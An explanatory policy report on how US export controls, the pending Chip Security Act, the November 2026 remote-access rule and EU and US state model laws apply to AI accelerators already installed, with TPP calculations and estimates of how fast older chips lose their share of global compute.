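# AI compute rules and the accelerators already installed

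## What do compute rules demand, and how can an installed accelerator fail them?

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor that performs many multiplications and additions in parallel, because those operations make up most of the arithmetic in an AI model. The two that come up most often in policy debates are the A100 and its faster successor, the H100, both made by the US company NVIDIA. "Compute" means computing power, and compute rules are the laws, export controls and proposed agreements that govern where AI chips may go, what features they must have and what they may be used for. When the United States imposed broad export controls on AI chips in October 2022, data centres already held a large stock of them. The installed base is all the accelerators already delivered and in service when a rule takes effect. Some of those chips cannot meet the new requirement. Whether that matters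 depends on what the rule measures and what event triggers it.

### Why training takes thousands of chips, and why governments regulate them

An AI model is a large set of adjustable numbers. Training sets those numbers by running data through the model and correcting it a little each time, which takes so much arithmetic that large models are trained on many chips at once. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). An H100 performs at most about 989 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision, a common setting for training. At that theoretical peak, one H100 would need some 320 years to reach 10²⁵ operations, and ten thousand would need about twelve days, though real training runs fall short of the peak. The network between the chips matters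 too, because each chip handles a share of the model or of the data and they must exchange intermediate results throughout training.

Developers built clusters with more chips because the chips themselves improved too slowly for their ambitions. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) report in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that the compute behind notable AI systems doubled roughly every six months over 13 years, while the computing power a dollar could buy took two years or more to double. One supercomputer the paper mentions has 20,000 H100s and draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling. Running a single copy of a finished model, called inference, takes far fewer chips, perhaps a few dozen.

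Chips are also easier to regulate than the other ingredients of AI. Anyone can copy published data or algorithms at almost no cost, but whoever holds a chip can shut others out by cutting its network connection or power, a property Sastry and colleagues call excludability. They add that officials can count chips, measure their speed and detect large groups of them, which fill buildings as big as several football fields and draw as much power as tens of thousands of households. A few firms dominate chip design, fabrication and the most advanced lithography machines, so a government can reach most of the world's supply through them.

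Sastry and colleagues concede several weaknesses in the case. Operators can put a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, and satellite images don't show which models a data centre trains. Some narrow models may be dangerous even with very little compute. Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for a given capability. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, concludes from that trend that export controls aimed at a fixed capability must keep widening, which increases the burden on exporters.

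A concentrated supply chain gives a government leverage over chips not yet made or sold. But after delivery, the holder has the power to exclude users, so a regulator has to work through the holder or through some function already in the chip.

### How US law measures a chip

A rule that limits performance needs a number. The American one is total processing performance, or TPP. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), a rule from the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, gives the formula:

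TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate computations, in trillions per second. Each computation multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a third. The industry counts this as two operations, which is why the formula contains a 2. Datasheets generally count the same way, so in practice the result is the datasheet speed times the bit length, the number of binary digits in the longest input to the multiplication. If a chip has several processing units, their values are added together. If different bit lengths give different results, the highest one counts.

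The speeds printed in NVIDIA's datasheets can be too high to use for calculating TPP. The company's chips can skip part of the work when a model has zeros in a suitable pattern, a feature called sparsity, and the datasheets list the faster speeds that result. NVIDIA (2024) notes in an H100 datasheet that the marked figures are half as high without sparsity, and TPP uses the lower figures.

For the A100, NVIDIA lists 312 trillion operations a second at 16 bits without sparsity, which gives a TPP of 312 × 16 = 4,992. At 8 bits the speed doubles, but the TPP stays the same (624 × 8 = 4,992). For the faster server version of the H100, NVIDIA lists 1,979 trillion at 16 bits with sparsity, or about 989 trillion without it, which gives a TPP of 989 × 16 = 15,824. The expansion-card version of the H100 is slower and has a TPP of about 12,100, so the product name alone does not determine a chip's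 TPP. The bureau's 2023 rule controls any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more. The A100 is 4 per cent above that threshold, and the server H100 is at more than three times the threshold. Slower chips can also fall under the rule if they pack enough performance into each square millimetre of silicon.

An H100-equivalent is an amount of computing power expressed as the number of H100s that would supply it. By TPP, an A100 counts as 4,992 ÷ 15,824, or about 0.32. The conversion is rough because TPP leaves out memory and networking. The fastest A100 moves 2,039 gigabytes a second to and from its memory, which is 0.61 of the H100's 3,350. On work limited more by memory speed than by arithmetic, its performance relative to an H100 is therefore nearly twice its TPP ratio.

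Because TPP adds up across chips, a government can also limit the total across many chips. As of February 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 740.29 License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* let exporters send a single recipient up to 26.9 million TPP a year, equivalent to about 1,700 H100s or 5,400 A100s.

### Four triggers

A rule's trigger is the event that makes it apply to a particular chip. Rules and proposals so far use four triggers: manufacture, transfer, use and possession.

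A rule that applies at manufacture sets conditions for new chips. CNAS describes one possible condition, offline licensing, in which a chip needs a licence to run, uses it up as it computes, and then slows down or stops. If a law required this of every chip made after a certain date, chips made earlier would remain lawful without it.

Export controls apply when a chip is transferred. US law distinguishes an export from the United States, a re-export from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer, which is a change of end use or end user within one foreign country. License review can depend on which of these takes place. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain exports from the United States to China and Macau. The chip must have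 a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, and the exporter must meet further conditions, including a test by an independent US laboratory. An H100 is under both limits. (Counting sparsity by mistake would give a TPP of 31,664 and wrongly rule it out.) But if the same H100 is already abroad, a re-export to China still faces a presumption of denial, as does an in-country transfer within China.

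A rule triggered by use applies to what someone does with a chip, however old the chip is. The EU's training threshold is one example, since 10²⁵ operations count the same on old chips as on new ones. Limits on remote access are another. They apply when a customer abroad rents computing power, even though no hardware crosses a border.

A rule triggered by possession applies to anyone who holds the chips. US Executive Order 14110 came close to this in October 2023. According to Ansari, it required cloud companies to report clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second with networking faster than 100 gigabits a second. That computing threshold is equivalent to roughly 101,000 H100s running at 16-bit precision. A later order revoked the executive order in January 2025. A cap on possession would be stricter than a reporting requirement because it would limit how much computing power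 one owner may hold.

### Four ways to fail, and which of them have a cure

An installed accelerator is non-compliant if it lacks a required feature, exceeds a performance limit, has an unknown location or owner, or is used for a restricted purpose. An owner can fix some of these faults much more fully than others.

A missing feature can sometimes be added to an installed chip. Location verification, an example of what the US Chip Security Act calls a chip security mechanism, may need little more than new software on a chip that can already prove its identity. A server at a known place sends the chip a signal and times the reply. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives after ten milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres of the server. CNAS reports that chips from the leading firms have many of the necessary features, including checks that only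 approved software has loaded. The H100 also has counters that record its operations, but Ansari considers them weak against a determined owner because engineers designed them for debugging and firmware can access them.

Other features require new silicon. One design in Ansari's survey spreads 10,000 small security blocks across a chip, each able to switch off essential logic until it receives a valid licence. The blocks would take up less than 1 per cent of an H100's area if included at the design stage, but nobody can add them to a finished chip. A retrofit, meaning any later addition of a required function to an installed chip or its surroundings, has to work with the chip's existing circuits.

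A chip that exceeds a performance limit does so because of its hardware, at least under a measure like TPP. The bureau's formula uses the theoretical maximum and assumes the highest value the manufacturer claims, so running the chip slowly or leaving it idle half the day doesn't lower its rated performance. A government can make the chip compliant by raising the limit. The United States did something close to that in January 2026, when it made the H100 eligible for case-by-case review without any change to the chip.

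When a chip's location or owner is unknown, the fault is in the records, and the chip itself may be identical to a compliant one. An honest owner can fix this with an inventory and an inspection. CNAS wrote in 2024 that neither exporters nor Commerce Department officials had a reliable way to know who held AI chips after export. It cites a reported case in which a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China. This suggests that a single inspection is weak evidence of where the chips will be a month later.

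Restricted use is the simplest violation to fix, because the operator only has to stop, but it may be the hardest for a regulator to detect. Ansari reports that software classifiers have identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model designs, using signs such as power draw and network traffic. Those results come from cooperative settings, and nobody has systematically tested the classifiers against operators who disguise their work. The classifiers also do worse when a developer spreads training over several providers.

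### A worked example

Suppose three chips are in a US data centre: an A100 bought in 2021, an H100 bought in 2023, and a newer chip bought after four hypothetical rules take effect. The newest chip has a TPP of 20,000, and only it has built-in location verification. The first rule requires location verification in every chip made after the rules take effect. The second requires a licence to export any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more. The third requires a permit to train a model with more than 10²⁵ operations, and the fourth forbids anyone to hold more than 1,000 H100-equivalents.

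| Rule and trigger | A100 bought in 2021 | H100 bought in 2023 | Chip bought after the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature mandate (manufacture) | Lacks the feature; rule does not apply | Lacks the feature; rule does not apply | Rule applies; chip complies |
| Performance limit on exports (transfer) | TPP 4,992: lawful where it stands, needs a licence to leave | TPP 15,824: same result | TPP 20,000: same result |
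| Limit on use (use) | Applies; about 1,000 chip-years at peak reach the limit | Applies; about 320 chip-years | Applies; about 250 chip-years |
| Cap on possession (possession) | Counts as 0.32; cap is about 3,170 chips | Counts as 1; cap is 1,000 chips | Counts as 1.26; cap is about 790 chips |

The date of manufacture matters only in the first row, and only because of that rule's trigger. If lawmakers attached the same feature mandate to transfer, the owner could keep running both older chips but could not lawfully sell them without first adding the feature. If lawmakers attached it to possession, both chips would violate the rule as soon as it took effect.

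An owner can also exceed the cap without buying anything new. A company with 4,000 lawfully acquired A100s would hold about 1,260 H100-equivalents and would have to give up about 830 of its chips. Buyers abroad might well want them, but each sale to those buyers would need an export licence.

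## Which rules reach chips that are already installed?

Most of the hypothetical rules above have counterparts in law or in bills before the US Congress. As of December 2026, none of these laws or bills would stop a company from keeping an accelerator it acquired lawfully. They apply when the owner ships the chip, sells it, uses it to train a very large model or, since November 2026, rents its computing power to certain foreign customers. For chips outside the United States, much depends on what counts as a transfer, which US regulators have recently defined more broadly.

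### Export controls and chips sold before the line moved

Under the export controls of October 2022, a chip needed a licence to go to China if its performance score reached 4,800 and it could exchange at least 600 gigabytes a second with other chips. NVIDIA responded with two models for Chinese customers, the A800 and the H800. These matched the A100 and H100 in speed at the precisions common in AI, but their links to other chips ran at 400 gigabytes a second. Both models exceeded the performance threshold but fell below the one for links, so exporters could ship them to China without a licence.

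*Where the Chips Fall*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, argues that officials had put too much weight on interconnect speed. Manufacturers could understate the speed of the links, or sell chips with configurable speeds that a buyer could adjust later. Developers could also make up for weaker chips by using more of them. The October 2023 revision dropped the interconnect test, according to *Access Alert*, from the consultancy Access Partnership. The Bureau of Industry and Security put the revision into effect on 17 November 2023. Without that test, the controls covered the A800 and H800 as well as the A100 and H100, although the chips themselves had not changed.

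Chips delivered in the thirteen months between the two rules remained lawful where they were. The revision applied to exports, re-exports and in-country transfers, so a company in Shanghai with 1,000 H800s could run them on 18 November for the same purposes as on 16 November. Selling them to another Chinese company now required a US licence, because the sale would be an in-country transfer of a controlled item. Suppliers also needed a licence to send the company more chips of the same model.

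BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. The rule reaches installed chips because it covers transfers within a country. If a Malaysian operator bought H100s in 2024 and now wants to sell them to a local company, it needs a licence because the chips are in Malaysia. Before the rule, their location was not a reason to require one. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates as an affected country, with an exception for preapproved companies.

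The requirement for the five countries does not apply if the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States. In that case, the supplier must send the bureau a monthly report listing the parties, the product, its TPP and the quantity. Chips already in transit when the rule appeared had 30 days to arrive under the old terms. The rule also abolished the low-processing-performance exception and its yearly allowance for each recipient.

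US export policy has also loosened. The case-by-case review that the Bureau of Industry and Security introduced in January 2026 covers the H200 (a version of the H100 with more memory) and less advanced chips that were already on sale in the United States. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 NVIDIA and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May. None had shipped by then, and NVIDIA later halted its H200 shipments to China. The change did not help the Shanghai company with the H800s, because a resale inside China is not an export from the United States.

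### A required feature for chips sent abroad

The Chip Security Act, still pending in early December 2026, would require chips to have certain features when they are transferred. In October, Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, compared the two versions of the annual defence bill, one passed by the full House and the other by a Senate committee. Maggie Eastland reported for Bloomberg in December, citing people familiar with the private negotiations, that congressional leaders and the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee had agreed to put the Act into the final defence bill with minimal changes. The negotiators had not released the final text, and both chambers still had to vote on it. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so enactment looks likely, but the wording could still change.

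The fullest public version is *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), which a Michigan congressman offered in June. It would oblige the commerce secretary to require a verification mechanism in any covered chip that is "exported, reexported, or in-country-transferred" to or within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to let officials reliably verify whether someone has diverted the chip to a destination of concern, such as a country under a US arms embargo. The amendment covers data-centre accelerators and the computers that contain them, but exempts central processing units and network switch chips.

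Huizenga's definition of a chip security mechanism is broad enough that very old hardware could comply. It includes timing a signal between the chip and a trusted server, and regular audits or inventories at the approved site. A US-based firm that keeps continuous control of its chips could also periodically attest that it can account for all of them. An A100 whose owner never installs tracking software could comply if an auditor counted it regularly and the secretary accepted audits for that region. The secretary could set different requirements for different regions and parties, but only using techniques that are feasible when the Act becomes law.

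If the president signs the bill in the second half of December 2026, the secretary would have to send Congress a report on suitable mechanisms within 210 days, by the second half of July 2027. Proposed regulations would be due within 270 days, by the second half of September, and the final rule within a year.

On the ordinary reading of "exported", the duty applies to shipments made after the requirement begins. The owner of an H100 that has been in a Frankfurt data centre since 2023 could therefore leave it there without adding a mechanism. Selling the chip to a company in Munich would be an in-country transfer, and the chip would then need one. The amendment has no grandfather clause for old models, so an A100 sold in 2028 would face the same duty as a newly made chip.

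US officials might still contact the Frankfurt owner. A separate clause would let the secretary verify the ownership and location of a covered chip that "has been exported" and keep a record of where it is and who uses it. The clause sets no earliest date, so its wording covers a chip exported in 2021. An owner could object that the secretary may use this power only to carry out the requirement on transfers, and so only for chips subject to that requirement. The power to demand information is worded more narrowly, covering people involved with a chip "being exported", which describes a new shipment better than an old one. Commerce could probably start a register of chips already installed abroad under this text, but it might depend on manufacturers and owners for some of the information.

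Huizenga's amendment also has rules of construction that protect owners. Under these rules, nothing in the amendment directs the secretary to require a kill switch, a geofence that stops a chip from working outside a permitted area, any other mechanism that hinders the chip, or location verification that needs physical changes to hardware. An owner abroad would therefore have good grounds to refuse if an official cited the Act as a reason to replace circuit boards. The rules are weaker than a ban, however, because they limit only what the Act obliges the secretary to do, and another clause preserves the department's existing enforcement powers.

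Under the last of these exclusions, the Act would not apply to any covered chip in the United States. A US cloud company could run its A100s until they failed without fitting a mechanism, but if it sold them to a buyer in Brazil, the requirement would apply on export.

Two years after enactment, and annually for three years after that, the secretary would have to assess whether the mechanisms need improvement. Any improvement would become compulsory "at the time the product is exported", re-exported or transferred within a country, so a chip that met the original requirements and stayed with its owner would not have to meet the new ones. The secretary could waive requirements that put an undue burden on US competitiveness, after giving Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification.

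According to Eastland, NVIDIA and other companies called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. NVIDIA later announced that it would require some cloud customers abroad to use its own tracking software.

### When renting out a chip becomes a transfer

For most of the past two decades, US export law did not treat rented computing power as an export. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces that position to a January 2009 advisory opinion, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reaffirmed in 2014. A remote customer receives results, while the hardware stays where it is. In October 2023, BIS barred unlicensed exports of advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" with headquarters in China or Macau, but the rule did not mention rental. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia,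 Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became leading importers of AI chips, and that data centres there sold computing power to Chinese companies that could not buy the chips.

The November 2026 rule is aimed at those data centres. Its new section 744.24 requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if the supplier knows they are going to a data centre abroad that provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to restricted companies. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of all the chips involved. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China, Russia and Iran. A Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese developer therefore counts. Knowledge includes awareness of a high probability that the chips are going to such a data centre, so a supplier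 cannot avoid the rule by choosing not to ask.

The threshold is roughly 750 H100s. Dividing 12,000,000 by the server H100's TPP of 15,824 gives 758.3, so the 759th chip exceeds it. National Law Review uses a slightly higher rating of 15,832 and gets 758 chips, or 95 servers with eight chips each. The number of chips is very different for other generations. The B200 and B300 in the table belong to Blackwell, NVIDIA's generation after the H100 and H200.

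| Chip | Approximate TPP | Chips needed to exceed 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 2,404 |
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

Only access for restricted companies counts towards the total, so an operator with 10,000 H100s could rent 700 of them to a Chinese firm and stay below the threshold of 12,000,000 TPP. At 16-bit precision, that threshold equals a peak of 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. A customer with that much computing power could reach the EU's training threshold of 10²⁵ operations in about 154 days at peak speed, or in a little over a year at 40 per cent of peak.

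The rule adds up a customer's access across "linked data centers", which share resources and balance workloads as a single system, so operators cannot avoid the threshold by splitting the customer's work among several buildings. A digital connection is enough to link data centers. Two linked sites that each give a restricted company access to 400 H100s provide about 12.7 million TPP together. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing power for restricted customers from the rest.

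For chips already in service, what matters most is how the rules treat a change in use. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes the bureau's position that switching a chip from a permitted use to a prohibited one is "considered a 'transfer (in-country)'". Suppose a Malaysian operator bought 1,000 H100s in 2024 and rented them all to a local bank. If the bank leaves in 2027 and the operator offers the same machines to the subsidiary of a Chinese AI company, the new contract requires a US licence even though no chip has moved. A separate analysis in the National Law Review (2026) also concludes that a chip already installed abroad can need new authorisation when its use changes.

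The duty falls on whoever holds or operates the hardware, even if that company had no part in importing it. It still applies when the chip is built into a foreign-made server. Suppliers that ship without a licence must warn buyers that a later change of use may need one, but only for transactions from 19 November 2026 onwards. The rule would not have required a warning to the Malaysian operator, who bought in 2024.

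The rule also covers remote access used to train or supply models for restricted companies, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), so it still applies when a local intermediary trains a model for a Chinese client. Commercial recommender systems, such as those that rank products in an online shop, are exempt if a report goes to the bureau. The exemption does not cover systems that generate new content.

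Section 744.24, like the Chip Security Act, does not cover chips in US data centres. A chip in Texas has not been exported, and an in-country transfer can only happen abroad. According to the National Law Review, the rule's text does not cover computing power rented from a US facility, even when the customer is Chinese.

### Existing contracts and past exports

A data centre that provided significant computing power to restricted companies before publication must obtain a licence within 90 days of the effective date to continue doing so. Counting from 19 November 2026, the deadline is 17 February 2027. An application still under review on that date would not be enough. The bureau will decide applications case by case. Existing contracts get a transition period but are not grandfathered.

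BIS warns that operators that miss the deadline will "face future export restrictions", an unusual penalty that threatens their next delivery more than the chips they already have. WilmerHale points out that the rule does not identify the prohibition that these licences would lift, or define "significant" for this purpose, though the bureau seems to have the 12,000,000 threshold in mind. A possible explanation is that continuing an old contract involves no change of use, so the bureau cannot easily call it a transfer. An operator with no plans to buy more American chips might decide that it has little to lose, but it would be relying on a narrow reading of an untested clause.

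The bureau has also reinterpreted its 2023 rule, and now says that exporting chips "for an entity" in China already included sending them to a data centre abroad where a Chinese company was the exclusive or primary remote user, meaning that it used more than half of the total computing power. A site with 500 H100s and a single Chinese tenant provides about 7.9 million TPP, well below the new threshold, but the tenant uses all of it. On the bureau's reading, exporting those chips without a licence was a violation if the exporter knew about the arrangement, and companies in that position should disclose it voluntarily.

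Morrison Foerster calls the bureau's claims about past deployments "contestable". The 2023 rule did not expressly cover rented computing power, and the bureau had published the opposite view about cloud services in general. If its new reading holds, the legal status of some installed chips has become doubtful even though their location, owner and use have not changed.

### Can the bureau regulate rented computing power at all?

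The bureau takes its powers from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers the movement of items. Its earlier guidance left cloud services alone because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". WilmerHale says the bureau had supported a bill called the Remote Access Security Act, apparently on the premise that it needed a change in the statute. The House passed the bill on 12 January 2026, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins, but it has not become law. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a policy brief in favour of the bill, also treats the bureau's power over cloud computing as something Congress still needs to clarify.

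BIS, however, describes section 744.24 as "a logical extension of existing controls". Export law has long restricted what buyers may do with an item as well as where it may go, and the new section is formally about chips and their end use. That argument is strongest when a supplier ships new hardware to a data centre knowing that restricted companies will use it. It is weaker for the Malaysian operator, which imported its chips lawfully and later signed a contract for a service. To win that case, BIS would have to persuade a court that the chips were transferred when the customer changed.

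The Commerce Department's own announcement, BIS (2026), describes the rule as written by and at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale reads that wording as evidence that agencies disagreed over whether to issue the rule. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, and the bureau could still revise the rule.

### Would a change of use trigger the Chip Security Act?

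Huizenga's amendment uses the definition of in-country transfer in the Export Control Reform Act, which is also the statutory basis for the November rule. If a switch to a prohibited use is a transfer under the rule, it is probably also one under the Chip Security Act. The Malaysian operator's 1,000 H100s would then need both a licence and a chip security mechanism as soon as the Chinese subsidiary became the customer. This is an inference from the two texts. No agency or court has ruled on it, and the final bill could define the term differently.

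The inference might cover more than the bureau wants. An in-country transfer is any change of end use or end user, prohibited or not. Read literally, that could include a cluster abroad that switches from weather forecasting to a chatbot, and perhaps one that gets a new tenant of any nationality. That reading would soon bring most rented chips outside the United States under the Act. I expect the Commerce Department to avoid that reading, if only because of the paperwork, and its older cloud guidance supports a narrower view in which a tenant never receives the chip.

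The narrow reading would change less in practice. A chip that moves to a prohibited use already needs a licence, and the department could make audits or location checks a condition of granting it.

### What the AI Overwatch Act would add

Congressional leaders have agreed to attach a second chip bill, the AI Overwatch Act, to the same defence package. Eastland reports that it would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. Lau and colleagues describe the version that circulated in November as a permanent ban on selling the most advanced chips to China. The two accounts may reflect different drafts. Either way, the ban applies to sales, so it would not require a Chinese company to give up accelerators it already has.

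The bill's remote-access provisions could reach chips that operators bought years ago, because they would restrict Chinese AI companies' use of advanced chips in data centres outside China. They might also settle much of the argument over statutory authority, since Congress would have legislated on remote access directly. But Lau and colleagues describe the November text as banning remote access to the most advanced chips. If the final version keeps that scope, operators abroad might still be able to rent out A100s and H100s, subject only to the bureau's rule. The final text would also determine whether existing contracts get time to wind down.

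A third bill in the package, the Match Act, would regulate the servicing of chipmaking machines after their sale. Earlier drafts would have stopped companies such as the Dutch firm ASML from servicing restricted machines that Chinese factories already use. According to Eastland, negotiators softened this ban to a requirement for US permission. A similar rule for accelerators would apply when a chip needed a repair or a firmware update, even if its owner and use stayed the same.

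### Rules for models, whatever the hardware

Laws on large AI models apply to developers and set thresholds for the computation used in training. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risks, which its developer must assess and reduce. The developer must also report serious incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. Its heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also uses the 10²⁶ threshold.

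None of these thresholds depends on the age of the chips, so a developer who combines old and new machines has to add up the computation done on both. The laws don't make any chip non-compliant, so a developer over the threshold can keep using the same hardware if it carries out the required assessments and reports. The EU Act's extra time for some existing products applies to models, not chips. A developer whose model was on the market before August 2025 has until August 2027 to comply.

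The EU and Californian laws also apply to chips that the US export rules leave out. Suppose a developer in Virginia owns 20,000 A100s, all bought in 2021, and offers its models in California and the EU. The developer needs no export licence or chip security mechanism as long as the chips stay in the country. But a training run using all the chips at peak speed would pass the EU compute threshold after about 19 days and the Californian one after about 185. With 20,000 H100s, it would take about 6 and 59 days.

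## How long do old accelerators stay important?

Export controls and the Chip Security Act mostly don't apply to an installed chip while its owner, location and use stay the same. That exemption matters less if newer chips, which the rules cover, soon supply nearly all of the world's computing power. At the current rate of growth, this will take about three years. But old chips don't become less powerful as their share shrinks. A group large enough to train a particular model today will still be large enough in 2030, if the chips last that long.

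### How much computing power is installed?

The most detailed public estimates come from Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI. According to its *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), the five largest chip designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by late 2025. The computing power sold by then was also about 20 million H100-equivalents, because powerful new chips offset the many that are weaker than an H100. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation, assuming a lag of one quarter between sale and use. A rule that exempts every chip made before a certain date would therefore also exempt chips that have not yet been installed.

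Growth has slowed since the rush that followed ChatGPT. Epoch AI reports that the computing power added each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before NVIDIA's next generation, Rubin. *AI chips*, Epoch AI's page of its latest findings, reports that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold over the past year. When additions grow at a steady rate for several years, the total ends up growing at nearly the same rate, so 2.5-fold a year is a reasonable figure for both. Extrapolated at that rate, the total sold would reach about 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026.

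The split by generation is clearest for NVIDIA, which accounts for about two-thirds of the world's AI computing power. The table adds up Epoch AI's estimates of NVIDIA's sales from January 2022 to October 2025.

| Generation | Main chips | Chips sold | Share of chips | Share of computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ampere | A100, A800 | 1.0 million | 11% | 3% |
| Hopper | H100, H200, H800, H20 | 5.9 million | 62% | 41% |
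| Blackwell | B200, B300 | 2.5 million | 27% | 56% |

Blackwell chips first shipped in late 2024, and within about a year they supplied more than half of the computing power on this list. Ampere and Hopper chips still made up nearly three-quarters of the total by number. Any programme that has to inspect or modify chips one at a time would therefore spend most of its effort on the older, weaker ones.

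The figures are uncertain. NVIDIA's chief executive said that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell chips outside China by October 2025. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares these numbers with its own model, which gives 4.3 million Hopper and 2.5 million Blackwell. The figures also depend on how chips are compared. Epoch AI uses 8-bit speed, which makes a B300 worth about 2.5 H100s, while total processing performance (TPP) makes it worth about 3.4.

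### The share left to exempt chips

Suppose a rule applies to every chip made after a certain date, and the world's total computing power on that date is S. If the total grows by a factor g each year, it reaches S × gᵗ after t years. If nobody retires any chips, the exempt ones still supply S, so their share is

S ÷ (S × gᵗ) = 1 ÷ gᵗ

The table gives the result for the current growth rate and for a hypothetical slowdown to 1.5.

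| Years after the rule | Share if g = 2.5 | Share if g = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 67% |
| 2 | 16% | 44% |
| 3 | 6.4% | 30% |
| 4 | 2.6% | 20% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 13% |

The exempt share falls below 10 per cent after two and a half years at the faster rate and after more than five and a half years at the slower one. A slowdown is plausible. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) says it is unclear whether exponential growth can continue past 2030, because AI would start to use a significant fraction of the world's electricity.

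The first broad US export controls provide a rough historical check. In the first nine months of 2022, just before those controls, NVIDIA sold chips equivalent to about 190,000 H100s. Three years later, those chips made up 1.7 per cent of the computing power it had sold since the start of 2022. The true share of pre-rule chips is somewhat higher, because Epoch AI's data leave out A100s sold in 2020 and 2021. The share is still well below the 6.4 per cent in the table, as expected after the surge of 2023.

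For some kinds of work, old chips' share of total capacity falls faster than the formula suggests. Epoch AI estimates that in one year raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, while the capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold. Agents depend heavily on memory and on communication between chips, as well as on arithmetic. Chips that supplied all the capacity at the start of that year would have supplied only 22 per cent of agent capacity by the end, compared with 38 per cent of raw computing capacity.

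By contrast, each year of delay multiplies the exempt stock by g, so starting the rule d years later raises it from S to S × gᵈ. A rule taking effect at the end of 2026 would exempt about 50 million H100-equivalents. If growth stays at 2.5 times a year, waiting until the end of 2027 would raise that to 125 million, and waiting another year would raise it to more than 310 million. At the end of 2030, exempt chips would supply 2.6 per cent of total compute under the earliest rule, 6.4 per cent under the second and 16 per cent under the third.

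The Chip Security Act would give the commerce secretary a year to issue the final rule. Epoch AI estimates that 72 per cent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, which leaves about 18 per cent for all other countries. If those proportions hold and the total grows from 50 million to 125 million H100-equivalents that year, the other countries would receive about 13 million, all of which would add to the exempt stock.

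Features that require new silicon take even longer. Petrie and Aarne propose a tamper-resistant processor that would check how each accelerator is used. They estimate that changing all the leading chip designs might take one to four years. At the current growth rate, the stock of accelerators without the feature would become 2.5 times as large in one year and 39 times as large in four.

### Is it enough to govern new chips?

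Some proposals would set conditions only for new chips and wait for the old ones to lose importance, so that nobody has to find, modify or confiscate chips already installed. The usual timetable comes from Petrie and Aarne, who use Epoch AI's data to estimate that an old generation stops being useful for frontier development (work on the most capable models) 2.7 to 3.9 years after the next one appears. Including the time needed to change the designs, they estimate that chips with the new processor would displace those without it in 3.7 to 7.9 years, or longer if growth slowed.

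*Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, a Forecasting AI Futures essay on timelines for hardware controls, lists a ban on making more non-compliant chips as one option. According to the essay, such a ban alone would eventually make compliant chips dominant. Replacing the computing capacity at major data centres would take perhaps three to five years.

Past behaviour gives these timetables some support. For NVIDIA designs from the V100 (the A100's predecessor) onwards, Epoch AI found that a median of 3.9 years passed between a chip's release and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5 years. But developers had access to better chips when they stopped using the old ones for their largest models, and a developer without that access would not have the same reason to stop.

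A fixed amount of computing also remains available however small its share becomes. Take 100,000 H100s running for 90 days at 40 per cent of their peak speed at 16 bits:

100,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second × 0.4 × 7.78 million seconds ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ operations

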